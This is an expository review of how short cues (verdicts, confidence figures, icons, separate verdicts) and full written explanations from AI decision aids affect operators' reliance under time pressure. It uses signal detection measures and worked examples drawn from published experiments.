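# Short Summaries and Full AI Explanations for Operators Under Time Pressure

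## Decision aids, short cues and how reliance is measured

A decision aid is a system that recommends an action or a judgement to an operator, who then accepts or rejects it. The operator may be an air traffic controller, an emergency dispatcher, a clinician, an analyst or someone who supervises AI agents. Many aids present their advice in two layers. The short cue is the part an operator can take in at a glance, such as a verdict, a confidence figure, an icon, a few keywords or a one-line summary. The full reasoning is the longer text that the aid gives to justify its advice. A layered display offers both, either side by side or with the text one click away. The practical question is whether the extra text helps operators tell good advice from bad or only makes them accept more of both.

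In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 300 online participants play staff in a university's student support office and gave about half of them a small layered display. A table listed a student's grades, exams, family background and tuition debts. A one-word prediction, "graduate" or "dropout", appeared next to the table, above a box with three facts from the table that supported the prediction. Participants then decided whether the student was on track or needed extra help. They took about seven seconds per case on average, and four of the 15 predictions were wrong.

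Reading the one word takes almost none of those seconds. But the word looks the same for a student with a hopeless record as for one who could go either way, so an operator who stops there has to find any reasons for doubt without help. The box might supply some, but it takes time to read and can persuade the operator to accept the prediction. Full reasoning may or may not reflect how an aid reached its advice. In this experiment it could not, because the researchers fixed the predictions beforehand and a simple rule then picked the three facts that best fitted each one. A wrong "dropout" prediction therefore came with supporting facts, just as a right one did.

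### Trust and reliance

People tend to confuse trust with reliance when they describe the danger as too much trust. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people come to depend on machines, Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an aid will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, what the operator actually does with the advice. In their account, beliefs about the aid influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on it, and the operator acts on that intention only if circumstances allow.

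Operators often don't rely on an aid even when they trust it. They may mean to use it but lack the time, or decide that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. Workload and self-confidence can also get in the way. Operators can also rely on an aid without trusting it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. A dispatcher with three seconds left may similarly accept a recommendation because there is no time to check it.

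People's stated trust in an aid is only loosely related to how often they follow it. Spillner and colleagues gave participants a trust questionnaire after the 15 cases, and the scores correlated with the rate of agreement with the aid at r = 0.25, accounting for about 6% of the variation between people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation of 0.425 between what people said about relying on an AI system and how often they followed it, but this still leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. A survey in which operators say they trust a new display is therefore weak evidence of how much they will rely on it.

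Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an aid matches how often the aid is right. It can be judged overall (trusting a mediocre aid moderately) or case by case (trusting the aid on the cases it gets right). The terms for behaviour are defined case by case. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Older work on automation calls these errors misuse and disuse, respectively.

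### Three levels of transparency

"More explanation" is a vague description of a display, and research on operators mostly uses a finer one. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, divided what an aid can show about itself into three levels:

- Level 1 covers the aid's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
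- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind that action, including the constraints the aid took into account.
- Level 3 covers what the aid expects to happen: predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty around those projections.

The model borrows from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, understands them, and then projects what comes next. Endsley's stages build on one another, but Chen and colleagues say their own levels need not. For example, an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its projected outcome (level 3) to decide well enough. The report includes no experiment to support this suggestion, but it is directly relevant to layered displays. A short cue can give both a verdict (level 1) and a figure for the chance of success (level 3), while the full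 reasoning mostly adds level 2. Experiments with uninhabited vehicles rarely test that combination because they usually add the levels in order, as Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) describe in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*.

Chen and colleagues also warn against treating higher trust as the aim. If an aid is unreliable, showing more of its workings ought to lower an operator's trust in it. They expected a drawback as well, because more information on the screen means more to read.

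### Hits, false alarms and bias

To see whether a display helps, researchers have to count what operators do with right and wrong advice separately. The usual tool is signal detection theory, which, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, applies wherever a person must tell two types of stimuli apart. Here the two types are right advice and wrong advice. Accepting right advice is a hit and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm and rejecting it is a correct rejection. The rates are

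$$H = \frac{\text{right advice accepted}}{\text{all right advice}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{wrong advice accepted}}{\text{all wrong advice}}$$

and the correct rejection rate is $1 - F$. Some authors turn the labels round and call a caught error the hit, so it pays to check.

The theory supposes that every piece of advice leaves the operator with some impression of how sound it is. Right advice makes a stronger impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The operator sets a cut-off somewhere along the scale and accepts whatever lies above it. Two numbers then describe the behaviour:

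$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and it is zero for an operator who cannot tell right advice from wrong. Response bias, $c$, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative value means that the operator leans towards agreeing with the aid, whether or not its advice is right. The formulas assume that both curves have the same spread, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does in its model of how people respond to AI recommendations.

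This separation makes the measures useful for layered displays. Written reasons could push the curves apart, making the operator better at telling right advice from wrong. Or they could leave the curves where they are and lower the cut-off, so that the operator accepts more right advice but also more wrong advice.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an aid gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation yields the correct decision. Display X shows a short cue, and Display Y adds the full reasoning to it.

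| | Display X | Display Y |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances of right advice (out of 80) | 70 | 74 |
| Rejections of wrong advice (out of 20) | 12 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 82 | 84 |
| Hit rate | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Correct rejection rate | 60% | 50% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| Bias c | −0.45 | −0.72 |

For display X, $z(0.875)$ is 1.15 and $z(0.40)$ is −0.25, which gives $d' = 1.15 + 0.25 = 1.40$ and $c = -(1.15 - 0.25)/2 = -0.45$. The same steps give the figures for Y.

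Operators with Y are two points more accurate overall than those with X, but they catch only half of the errors, compared with 60% for X. Sensitivity is almost the same, since a gap of 0.04 is negligible with only 20 wrong cases. The difference is that operators with Y are more inclined to agree with the recommendations. Because four in five recommendations are correct, accepting more of them, right and wrong alike, raises overall accuracy. An operator who accepted every recommendation without reading it would score 80%.

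The ranking also depends on how often the aid errs. If both pairs of rates stay the same but half of the advice is wrong, X scores about 74 and Y about 71. The two score the same when one recommendation in three is wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about laboratory results, because experimenters often include far more wrong advice than a working aid would produce.

Then there are the stakes. Compared with X, display Y saves four needless rejections and lets two more errors through. If acting on wrong advice costs more than twice as much as turning down right advice, X is the better display in spite of its lower accuracy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) builds this into the definition, treating over-reliance as a cut-off too lenient for the stakes. For an operator deciding whether to accept advice, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

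$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times k\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of times worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice. With 20% wrong advice, $d' = 1.4$ and $k = 1$, the best cut-off is about −0.99, more lenient than either display produced, and an operator who adopted it would wave through about six errors in ten. With $k = 4$ it is exactly zero. So a leaning towards the aid is no fault in itself, and whether it is excessive depends on what an error costs.

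*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with results close to the invented case. Natural-language explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the aid gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against reading the overall gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

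Experiments often contain few wrong cases. The student support task has four, so one participant's false alarm rate can take only five values, and $z$ is infinite if the rate is 0 or 1. A common correction adds half a case to the false alarm count and one to the total, so zero false alarms out of four becomes 0.5/5, or 10%. Averaging over many participants helps more than this correction.

### When the operator answers twice

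Acceptance rates have a blind spot. If an operator accepts wrong advice, the aid may have talked the operator out of a correct view, or the operator may have held the same wrong view all along. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters ethically as well as statistically, and their remedy is to ask for an answer before the advice appears and another one after it. They then discard the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can say from those whether the person relied on the aid or on their own judgement. Two measures remain:

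$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong first answer to right advice}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and an operator who discriminated perfectly would score 1 on each.

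Suppose the operators in the worked example had answered before seeing the advice, and never abandoned an answer the aid agreed with. Suppose also that their first answers were right in 60 of the 80 cases where the advice was right, and in 14 of the 20 where it was wrong. To reach 70 acceptances of right advice, users of display X must have switched in 10 of the 20 cases where they were wrong at first, a relative AI reliance of 50%. They kept their answer in 12 of the 14 cases where they were right and the advice was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 86%. With display Y, relative AI reliance was 70% (14 of 20) and relative self-reliance was 71% (10 of 14). The extra text made operators more likely to switch to the aid's answer, whether or not it was right.

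The same numbers give different rates of over-reliance depending on how the term is defined. Users of display X accepted eight wrong recommendations, but in six of those cases they had already made the same mistake themselves, so the aid changed their minds only twice. Over-reliance is 40% if it includes every acceptance of wrong advice (8 of 20), but 14% if it includes only abandoned right answers (2 of 14). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives a third formula, which divides by all cases of initial disagreement and would produce a rate of 6% (2 of 34). Over-reliance figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable. Here the term is used broadly, to mean any acceptance of wrong advice.

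Three experiments show why both relative measures are necessary, since a single figure for agreement would have blurred their results. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 online workers judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, with half of the AI's advice wrong by design. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance stayed near 70%, so this looks like a real gain. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the opposite trade-off when 126 people classified images. Explanations shown beside confidence scores made participants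 better at keeping right answers but worse at giving up wrong ones.

Studies still often use a single figure to measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, chosen because they measured appropriate reliance in some form. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only eight under-reliance. In 20 of the experiments, the participants were lay people or online workers.

The two-answer method has its own drawback, because asking for a first answer changes the task. Spillner and colleagues compared people who answered before seeing the prediction with people who saw it at once. Those who answered first took longer over the study, an average of 16.4 minutes against 13.8, and accepted more of the wrong predictions. An operator with only a few seconds will seldom have time to answer twice, so the hit rate and the correct rejection rate are more usable for that kind of work.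 Yet 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked for a first answer.

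## What a short cue can carry

In the student support task, the short cue was a single word. An aid could present the same prediction in other ways that take only slightly longer to read, and each leaves out different information.

| Cue | Example | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Dropout" | The recommended answer | How likely it is to be right, and why |
| Verdict with confidence | "Dropout, 60%" | An estimate of how likely the answer is to be right | The source of the doubt |
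| Keywords or icons | "Dropout: failed exams, tuition debt" | Some facts in favour of the answer | Facts against it, and the steps from facts to answer |
| Separate verdicts | "Grades: dropout. Finances: graduate. Overall: dropout" | Which evidence points which way | The weight of each part, and whether the parts share an error |

The other three cues, unlike a bare verdict, can differ between cases with the same recommendation, but this helps only if the differences are related to whether the aid is right.

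### Confidence figures

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested confidence labels under near-ideal conditions. They had 131 undergraduates choose uninhabited vehicles for 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds for each. An automated aid recommended one of two vehicles and was wrong a quarter of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers taught them that these labels meant it was right 90% or 60% of the time. The labels were accurate, as 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were right in each block of 100 missions.

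Overall, the labels made no measurable difference. Students who saw them accepted 89% of the right advice and rejected 72% of the wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for the others. But they did not ignore the labels:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
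| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

The labels shifted the students' cut-off but barely changed their sensitivity. Each label appeared on half of the missions, so the two shifts roughly cancelled out.

The students were right to rely on confident advice. If both kinds of error are equally bad and sensitivity is about 2, the best cut-off is around −0.2 for advice that is right 60% of the time and −1.1 for advice that is right 90% of the time. The students' cut-offs were close to the first value and well short of the second. In the signal detection model, perfect use of the labels raises accuracy only from about 87.2% to 88.7%, and the ideal operator still misses more than half of the errors in highly confident advice. The gain is small partly because "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so the label alone never justified choosing the other vehicle.

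In McGuirl and Sarter's study of in-flight icing, which Tatasciore and colleagues review, pilots who saw the system's changing confidence level were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. A common strategy was to reject every low-confidence recommendation. This meant rejecting some correct advice, but it helped overall because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time.

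Confidence could also help indirectly, by prompting operators to check the detail when they need it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with two versions of the display. In one block the students saw how the aid weighted each vehicle's capabilities, and in the other they also saw its calculations and projected outcomes. The fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from about 86% to 91% and left rejection of wrong advice almost unchanged. It did not help more when confidence was low. But the students had no second task. In experiments where people did have a second task, graded alarms (such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high") have worked better than two-state alarms, so busy operators may depend more on such cues.

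Even when confidence scores are accurate, an operator who sees "60%" on each of ten recommendations knows only that about four are wrong, not which four. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives this as the reason confidence scores in earlier work improved trust calibration but not the accuracy of decisions. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence over-relied less but under-relied more, which again looks like a change in bias.

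Finer markings have not clearly solved the problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on a language model's whole answer, on each token (a word or part of a word) and on each relation between facts. On a five-point scale, people's confidence in their own final answers fell from 4.25 without markings to 4.09 with one mark per answer and 3.96 with marks on relations. Marks on tokens had no significant effect. The researchers found no sign that any of these effects depended on whether the model was right.

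### Confidence as a predictor of good decisions

Studies of loan and hiring decisions seem more favourable to confidence figures. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 online participants decided on eight loan applications. High AI confidence made them agree with the AI more and report less mental effort. Yet they ranked information about the AI, including its confidence, as less important to their decisions than the loan details or the explanations, so people may not notice how much a confidence figure sways them.

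*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combines part of these data with a hiring study, for a total of 242 people. It describes AI confidence as the strongest predictor of human accuracy. High confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8, a rise from about 49% to 73% correct among people who saw a general account of the model's rules. An explanation specific to the case multiplied the odds by about 1.5.

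But this analysis covered only cases in which the AI was right, so anything that made people agree with it more often would look like a gain in accuracy. A separate analysis of wrong advice used 133 decisions, all involving low-confidence advice. Neither analysis shows how often people followed advice that was both confident and wrong, which is the figure an operator's employer would most want. The loan task makes this gap more serious. Cau and Spano balanced its eight cases by correctness, confidence and predicted outcome, which implies that confident predictions were wrong as often as low-confidence ones. Using confidence to decide when to follow the AI would therefore not have improved participants' accuracy.

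A confidence figure can also affect how sure operators are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Their ratings differed less by whether the advice was right (5.8) or wrong (5.7). Adding a written explanation made no difference.

### When the figure is wrong

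An AI's confidence figures are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the advice marked 80% is right. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects of figures that were modestly too high or too low. In the study, 126 people identified cities from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence figures averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

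| Average confidence shown | 60% | 70% (accurate) | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy over first answers (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

When the AI's confidence figures were off by ten points in either direction, people lost around 40% of the benefit of having the AI. They accepted more wrong advice when the figures were too high and rejected more correct advice when they were too low. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as such, and 29% of those with the underconfident one. The groups reported similar levels of trust, so a trust survey would not have revealed the problem.

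Warning operators about a bad confidence figure does not replace correcting it. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave feedback during practice. About three quarters of participants now recognised the bias, but they came to doubt the AI's predictions as well as its confidence figures, when they could have just added ten points to the figures or subtracted ten. They accepted wrong advice from the overconfident AI less often but rejected right advice more often, and their results did not improve significantly.

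This is a practical problem for aids built on language models, because the easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a test in which models rated each of four mutually exclusive answers to a question. The ratings should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the researchers presented the answers as the user's, and between 198% and 315% when they presented them as the model's own. The second case applies to an aid that rates its own recommendation. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that a stated confidence figure reflects how firmly a model holds to an answer better than it reflects whether the answer is right.

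Whether a model reports its confidence can also depend on the form of the question. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked six language models about their confidence in their own work on a child-welfare prediction task. In 331 cases, a model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a confidence category when given a set of options. A display that uses "high", "medium" or "low" could therefore show an assessment where a request for a number would have produced none.

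### Where to set the colours

Designers often replace the figure with a colour, and then have to decide where green ends. Suppose that $q$ is the calibrated chance that the advice is right, and that accepting wrong advice is $k$ times as costly as rejecting right advice. Accepting has an expected cost of $(1-q)k$ and rejecting has an expected cost of $q$. An operator with nothing else to go on should accept when

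$$q > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 80% if accepting wrong advice is four times as bad, and 91% if it is ten times as bad. In the vehicle task, "somewhat confident" advice at 60% should be shown in green only if $k$ were below 1.5, and "highly confident" advice should not be green if $k$ were above 9. The same confidence level can therefore need different colours in different jobs, or for different decisions on the same screen.

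Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the same reasoning to security alerts. Here the figure is the chance that an alert is a real attack, and an analyst either escalates the alert or closes it. If a missed attack costs $C_{FN}$ and a needless investigation costs $C_{FP}$, the analyst should escalate when the chance of an attack is at least

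$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

When a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, this is 1/11, or about 9%. An alert with a 15% chance of being an attack should then be red, even though 15% sounds reassuring. The authors simulated three rules on a standard set of network traffic, counting a false alarm as one unit of cost and a miss as ten. One of their two detection models gave these results:

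| Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Escalate at 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Escalate at 9%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

The 70% rule represents analysts who act only when a raw score looks high. This is an assumption, since no people took part and the simulated analysts always follow their rule. The third rule changes both the threshold and the calibration, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The additional safety rule for uncertain alerts has no effect at this cost ratio, because it applies between 45% and 55%, far above the 9% at which analysts already escalate.

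A bigger difficulty is that the third rule produces 57% more false alarms than the first. The calculation gives each false alarm the same weight, however many came before it. Analysts get tired of false alarms, though, and may stop taking red seriously if most red alerts turn out to be harmless. The formula is a good starting point for setting colours, but only a trial with operators can show whether they still respond to the colours after a long shift.

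### Keywords and icons on a smartwatch

Keywords and icons can carry some of the reasons for a recommendation. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, built an assistant whose explanations fit on a smartwatch. It recommends a phone or computer action based on video from the wearer's point of view. The system works as follows:

1. One vision model describes the wearer's actions in two-second clips, and another lists the objects visible in the last five seconds. Each item comes with a confidence word, from "very low" to "very high".
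2. From this text, the language model GPT-4 estimates the wearer's activity, the object they are using and their location.
3. It infers a short-term goal, such as cooking a meal.
4. It recommends an action, such as searching for a cooking video.
5. The watch shows the recommendation with four icons and a few words each for the goal, activity, object and location.

The instructions to GPT-4 go from observations to a goal to a recommendation, but its answer format puts the goal first. Unless the model worked through the steps before answering, it named the goal before the observations meant to support it. The icons may therefore not show how the system reached its advice. They also omit the other activities and locations GPT-4 considered, where an operator might look for signs of a mistake.

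The system calculates confidence by combining what the model states with how consistent it is. GPT-4 first gives a reference answer, with the randomness of its output turned down to a minimum, and states a confidence $c_0$. The researchers then turn the randomness up and collect five more answers to the same prompt, each with its own stated confidence $c_i$. A separate program scores how close each is in meaning to the reference answer, $s_i$. The result is

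$$c_{\text{hybrid}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{c_0 + c_i}{2}\, s_i$$

For example, suppose every stated confidence is 0.8. If all five new answers have a similarity of 0.9 to the first, the score is 0.72. If two of them recommend something else and have a similarity of 0.4, the score drops to 0.56. A model that makes the same mistake in all six answers still gets a high score.

The system converts the score into one of five levels according to its rank among other scores. "High" therefore means higher than for most recommendations and does not correspond to a fixed probability of being correct. Wang and colleagues had three people rate how likely the recommendations for 27 videos were to be correct. The combined score correlated with these ratings at 0.56, while GPT-4's stated confidence alone correlated at only 0.17, which was not statistically significant. This small test used human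 opinion as its benchmark, but the results favour checking a model's consistency over relying on its stated confidence.

### What the icons did

In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, 44 people in a laboratory watched 30-second videos on a desktop computer, imagined they were wearing the camera, and accepted or dismissed recommendations on a simulated watch. Everyone used four versions of the display, each for ten videos. One gave no explanation, one had a scrollable paragraph, and one always showed the four icons. The fourth, an adaptive version, opened the icons automatically when confidence was low and otherwise hid them behind a button. Half of the recommendations in each version had low confidence.

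| Compared with no explanation | Paragraph | Icons always shown | Adaptive icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | +4.6 s | +1.9 s | +2.7 s |
| Acceptance rate | No clear change | +6.8 points | No clear change |
| Trust (7-point scale) | +0.41 | +0.45 | No clear change |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (7-point scale) | +0.48 | +0.70 | No clear change |

Participants found that the icons took less effort to read than the paragraph, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but deciding took about the same effort in all versions. They were somewhat less satisfied with the icons as explanations. Thirty people complained that the paragraph was too long, while 23 had trouble with the icons or the logic connecting them.

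The higher acceptance rate alone cannot show whether people relied too much on the recommendations, a risk Wang and colleagues raise when they warn of "superficial trust" based on simplicity. Suppose that half of the recommendations were good, and that without icons people accepted 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, or 60% overall. A rise to 67% could be a clear improvement, with people accepting 94% of the good ones and still only 40% of the bad ones. It could equally be a clear failure, with people accepting 80% of the good ones and 54% of the bad ones.

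The published results do not split acceptance by the quality of the advice, which would have been hard to do because participants were judging whether a suggestion suited somebody else's needs in a video. Splitting acceptance by high and low confidence would have been possible, and would have given some indication of whether it varied with quality. The paper suggests that people with icons had less time to overthink, but its timings count against this, because people with no explanation acted even faster and accepted less.

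The adaptive version is the closest of the four to a layered display. It was no faster than showing the icons all the time, and participants were less satisfied with its recommendations. Thirty of the 44 disliked the extra effort, such as having to press a button, although 28 wanted more control over the length of explanations. Opening the detail only when the aid is unsure may still be a sound idea, but it needs a confidence score that picks out the errors. This score's correlation with human ratings was 0.56, which leaves the explanation closed for plenty of wrong advice. The experiment also can't show whether opening explanations automatically helped people reject bad suggestions, again because the results are not split by quality.

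### Separate verdicts

An aid that draws on several kinds of evidence can show a verdict for each. One would expect this to help operators notice problems, since conflicting verdicts look like a warning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. They judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. A language model assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both together, which gave the overall verdict. Half the participants saw only the overall verdict, and the others saw all three. A quarter of the overall verdicts were wrong, and participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car.

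The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was wrong equally often whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether to accept the advice, but participants treated it as one.

| | Overall verdict only | All three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Partial verdicts agree** | | |
| Right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
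| **Partial verdicts conflict** | | |
| Right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the partial verdicts agreed, seeing them made people more willing to accept the advice, moving the bias from about −0.43 to −0.76. Sensitivity was close to zero either way, at 0.23 and 0.17. Seeing the verdicts conflict was supposed to help, but it had almost no effect.

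Accuracy still rose by 3.8 points where the verdicts agreed, because most of the advice was right. Participants would have been 75% accurate if they had accepted all the advice, but they stayed below 67% overall in every version of the display. A push towards agreement was therefore useful on average for these buyers. It would be harmful for operators who are better than the aid, or whose main job is to catch its rare errors.

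Treating agreement as confirmation makes sense if the sources are independent. Here both partial verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake about the price twice. A display with three matching verdicts doesn't show this. The paper suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict implies for reliability. That would remove the false reassurance, but no one has tested whether it would make people use the conflict. The experiment may also understate the value of conflict as a warning. In a working aid, disagreement between sources could well be a sign of error, and operators who learned the outcomes of their decisions might come to recognise that sign.

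### Gist or detail

A one-line summary can state the overall meaning of the evidence or repeat a few particulars. Psychologists call these gist and verbatim representations. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of summary in two experiments with 54 people each. Participants chose between two options, such as two apartments, by uncovering one fact at a time and deciding when to stop. They could type notes and ask an assistant to summarise them. One version summarised the gist of the comparison and the other preserved the details. A third group had no assistant. The summaries contained no recommendation, so the experiments are about gathering evidence and only indirectly about accepting advice.

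In the first experiment, the two kinds of summary led to equally accurate choices. The second used invented scenarios and deducted points for each fact, and the two kinds again did equally well overall. Gist summaries did better when the facts arrived in random order of importance, so that people could not tell from the sequence whether more searching would help. People with gist summaries also rated their confidence in the information 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale. That could be a drawback in a decision aid if confidence rises whether or not the summary is right.

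There is only weak evidence for Quan and Chin's suggestion that gist also helps people stop searching at the right time. In the second experiment, 44% of people with gist summaries stopped within the best range, against 42% of those with detailed ones, and none of the comparisons in either experiment was statistically significant. Summaries also didn't make the work shorter. People with an assistant of either kind uncovered about nine more facts per scenario than people without one. Each fact took three points off their score, so the extra facts lowered it by roughly 28 points, while their better choices raised it by only about nine.

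## How written reasoning changes what people accept

Full reasoning takes longer to read than a verdict or a row of icons, so it has to improve decisions enough to justify the extra time. There are two competing accounts of how it affects decisions.

According to the checking account, reasons help operators catch bad advice they would otherwise have accepted, because operators can compare a stated fact with the record or notice that a conclusion doesn't follow. According to the persuasion account, most operators take the presence of reasons and the fluent, detailed text as a sign of the aid's competence, without testing any of it.

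If written reasoning helps operators check advice, they should get better at telling right advice from wrong, which signal detection theory calls higher sensitivity. Reasoning that only persuades them should make them agree more often whether the advice is right or wrong, which is a shift in response bias. Overall agreement can rise in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring how often operators accept right and wrong advice separately.

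Readers also need something they can check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises an argument by Fok and Weld that people working with an AI rarely gain from explanations, because explanations do not help them verify the answer. For example, a reader who doesn't know the true figure can't tell when an explanation argues soundly from a false one.

### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both accounts with 308 online participants in the United States. Each person had help from a fictional AI called Theta in answering eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this and got no feedback. They had no deadline and took a little over a minute per question on average.

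Theta's answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both the explanation and the sources. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, so they had a supporting paragraph for each.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
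| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Sensitivity d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Bias c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

The last two rows apply the signal detection formulas to the average rates. Sensitivity is negative in two columns because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible.

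Explanations made people more willing to accept answers, shifting their cut-off by about a quarter of a unit with or without sources. They had a small and inconsistent effect on sensitivity, which is how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by 5, but with sources they raised acceptance of wrong answers slightly more than acceptance of right ones. Sources barely changed the cut-off, but they raised sensitivity by about 0.5 without an explanation and 0.3 with one.

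People's ratings also fit the persuasion account. On a seven-point scale for how well an explanation justified the answer, they gave 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. When they saw no explanation or sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers, and adding an explanation reduced this to 28%. Operators who stop asking questions lose one of their few chances to discover an error.

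Overall, people with sources alone got 53% of the questions right, compared with 48% for those with explanations alone and 45% for those with bare answers. If the same acceptance rates held for an aid that was right 80% of the time, people would score 66% with explanations alone, 65% with sources alone and 69% with both. Those with both would still accept more than three quarters of the wrong answers.

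Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those who opened a source after a wrong answer went on to answer correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. They also took about twice as long, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. The comparison is loose because participants chose whether to open a source, and the more careful ones may have done better anyway. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which operators can't assume of the sources an aid gives them at work.

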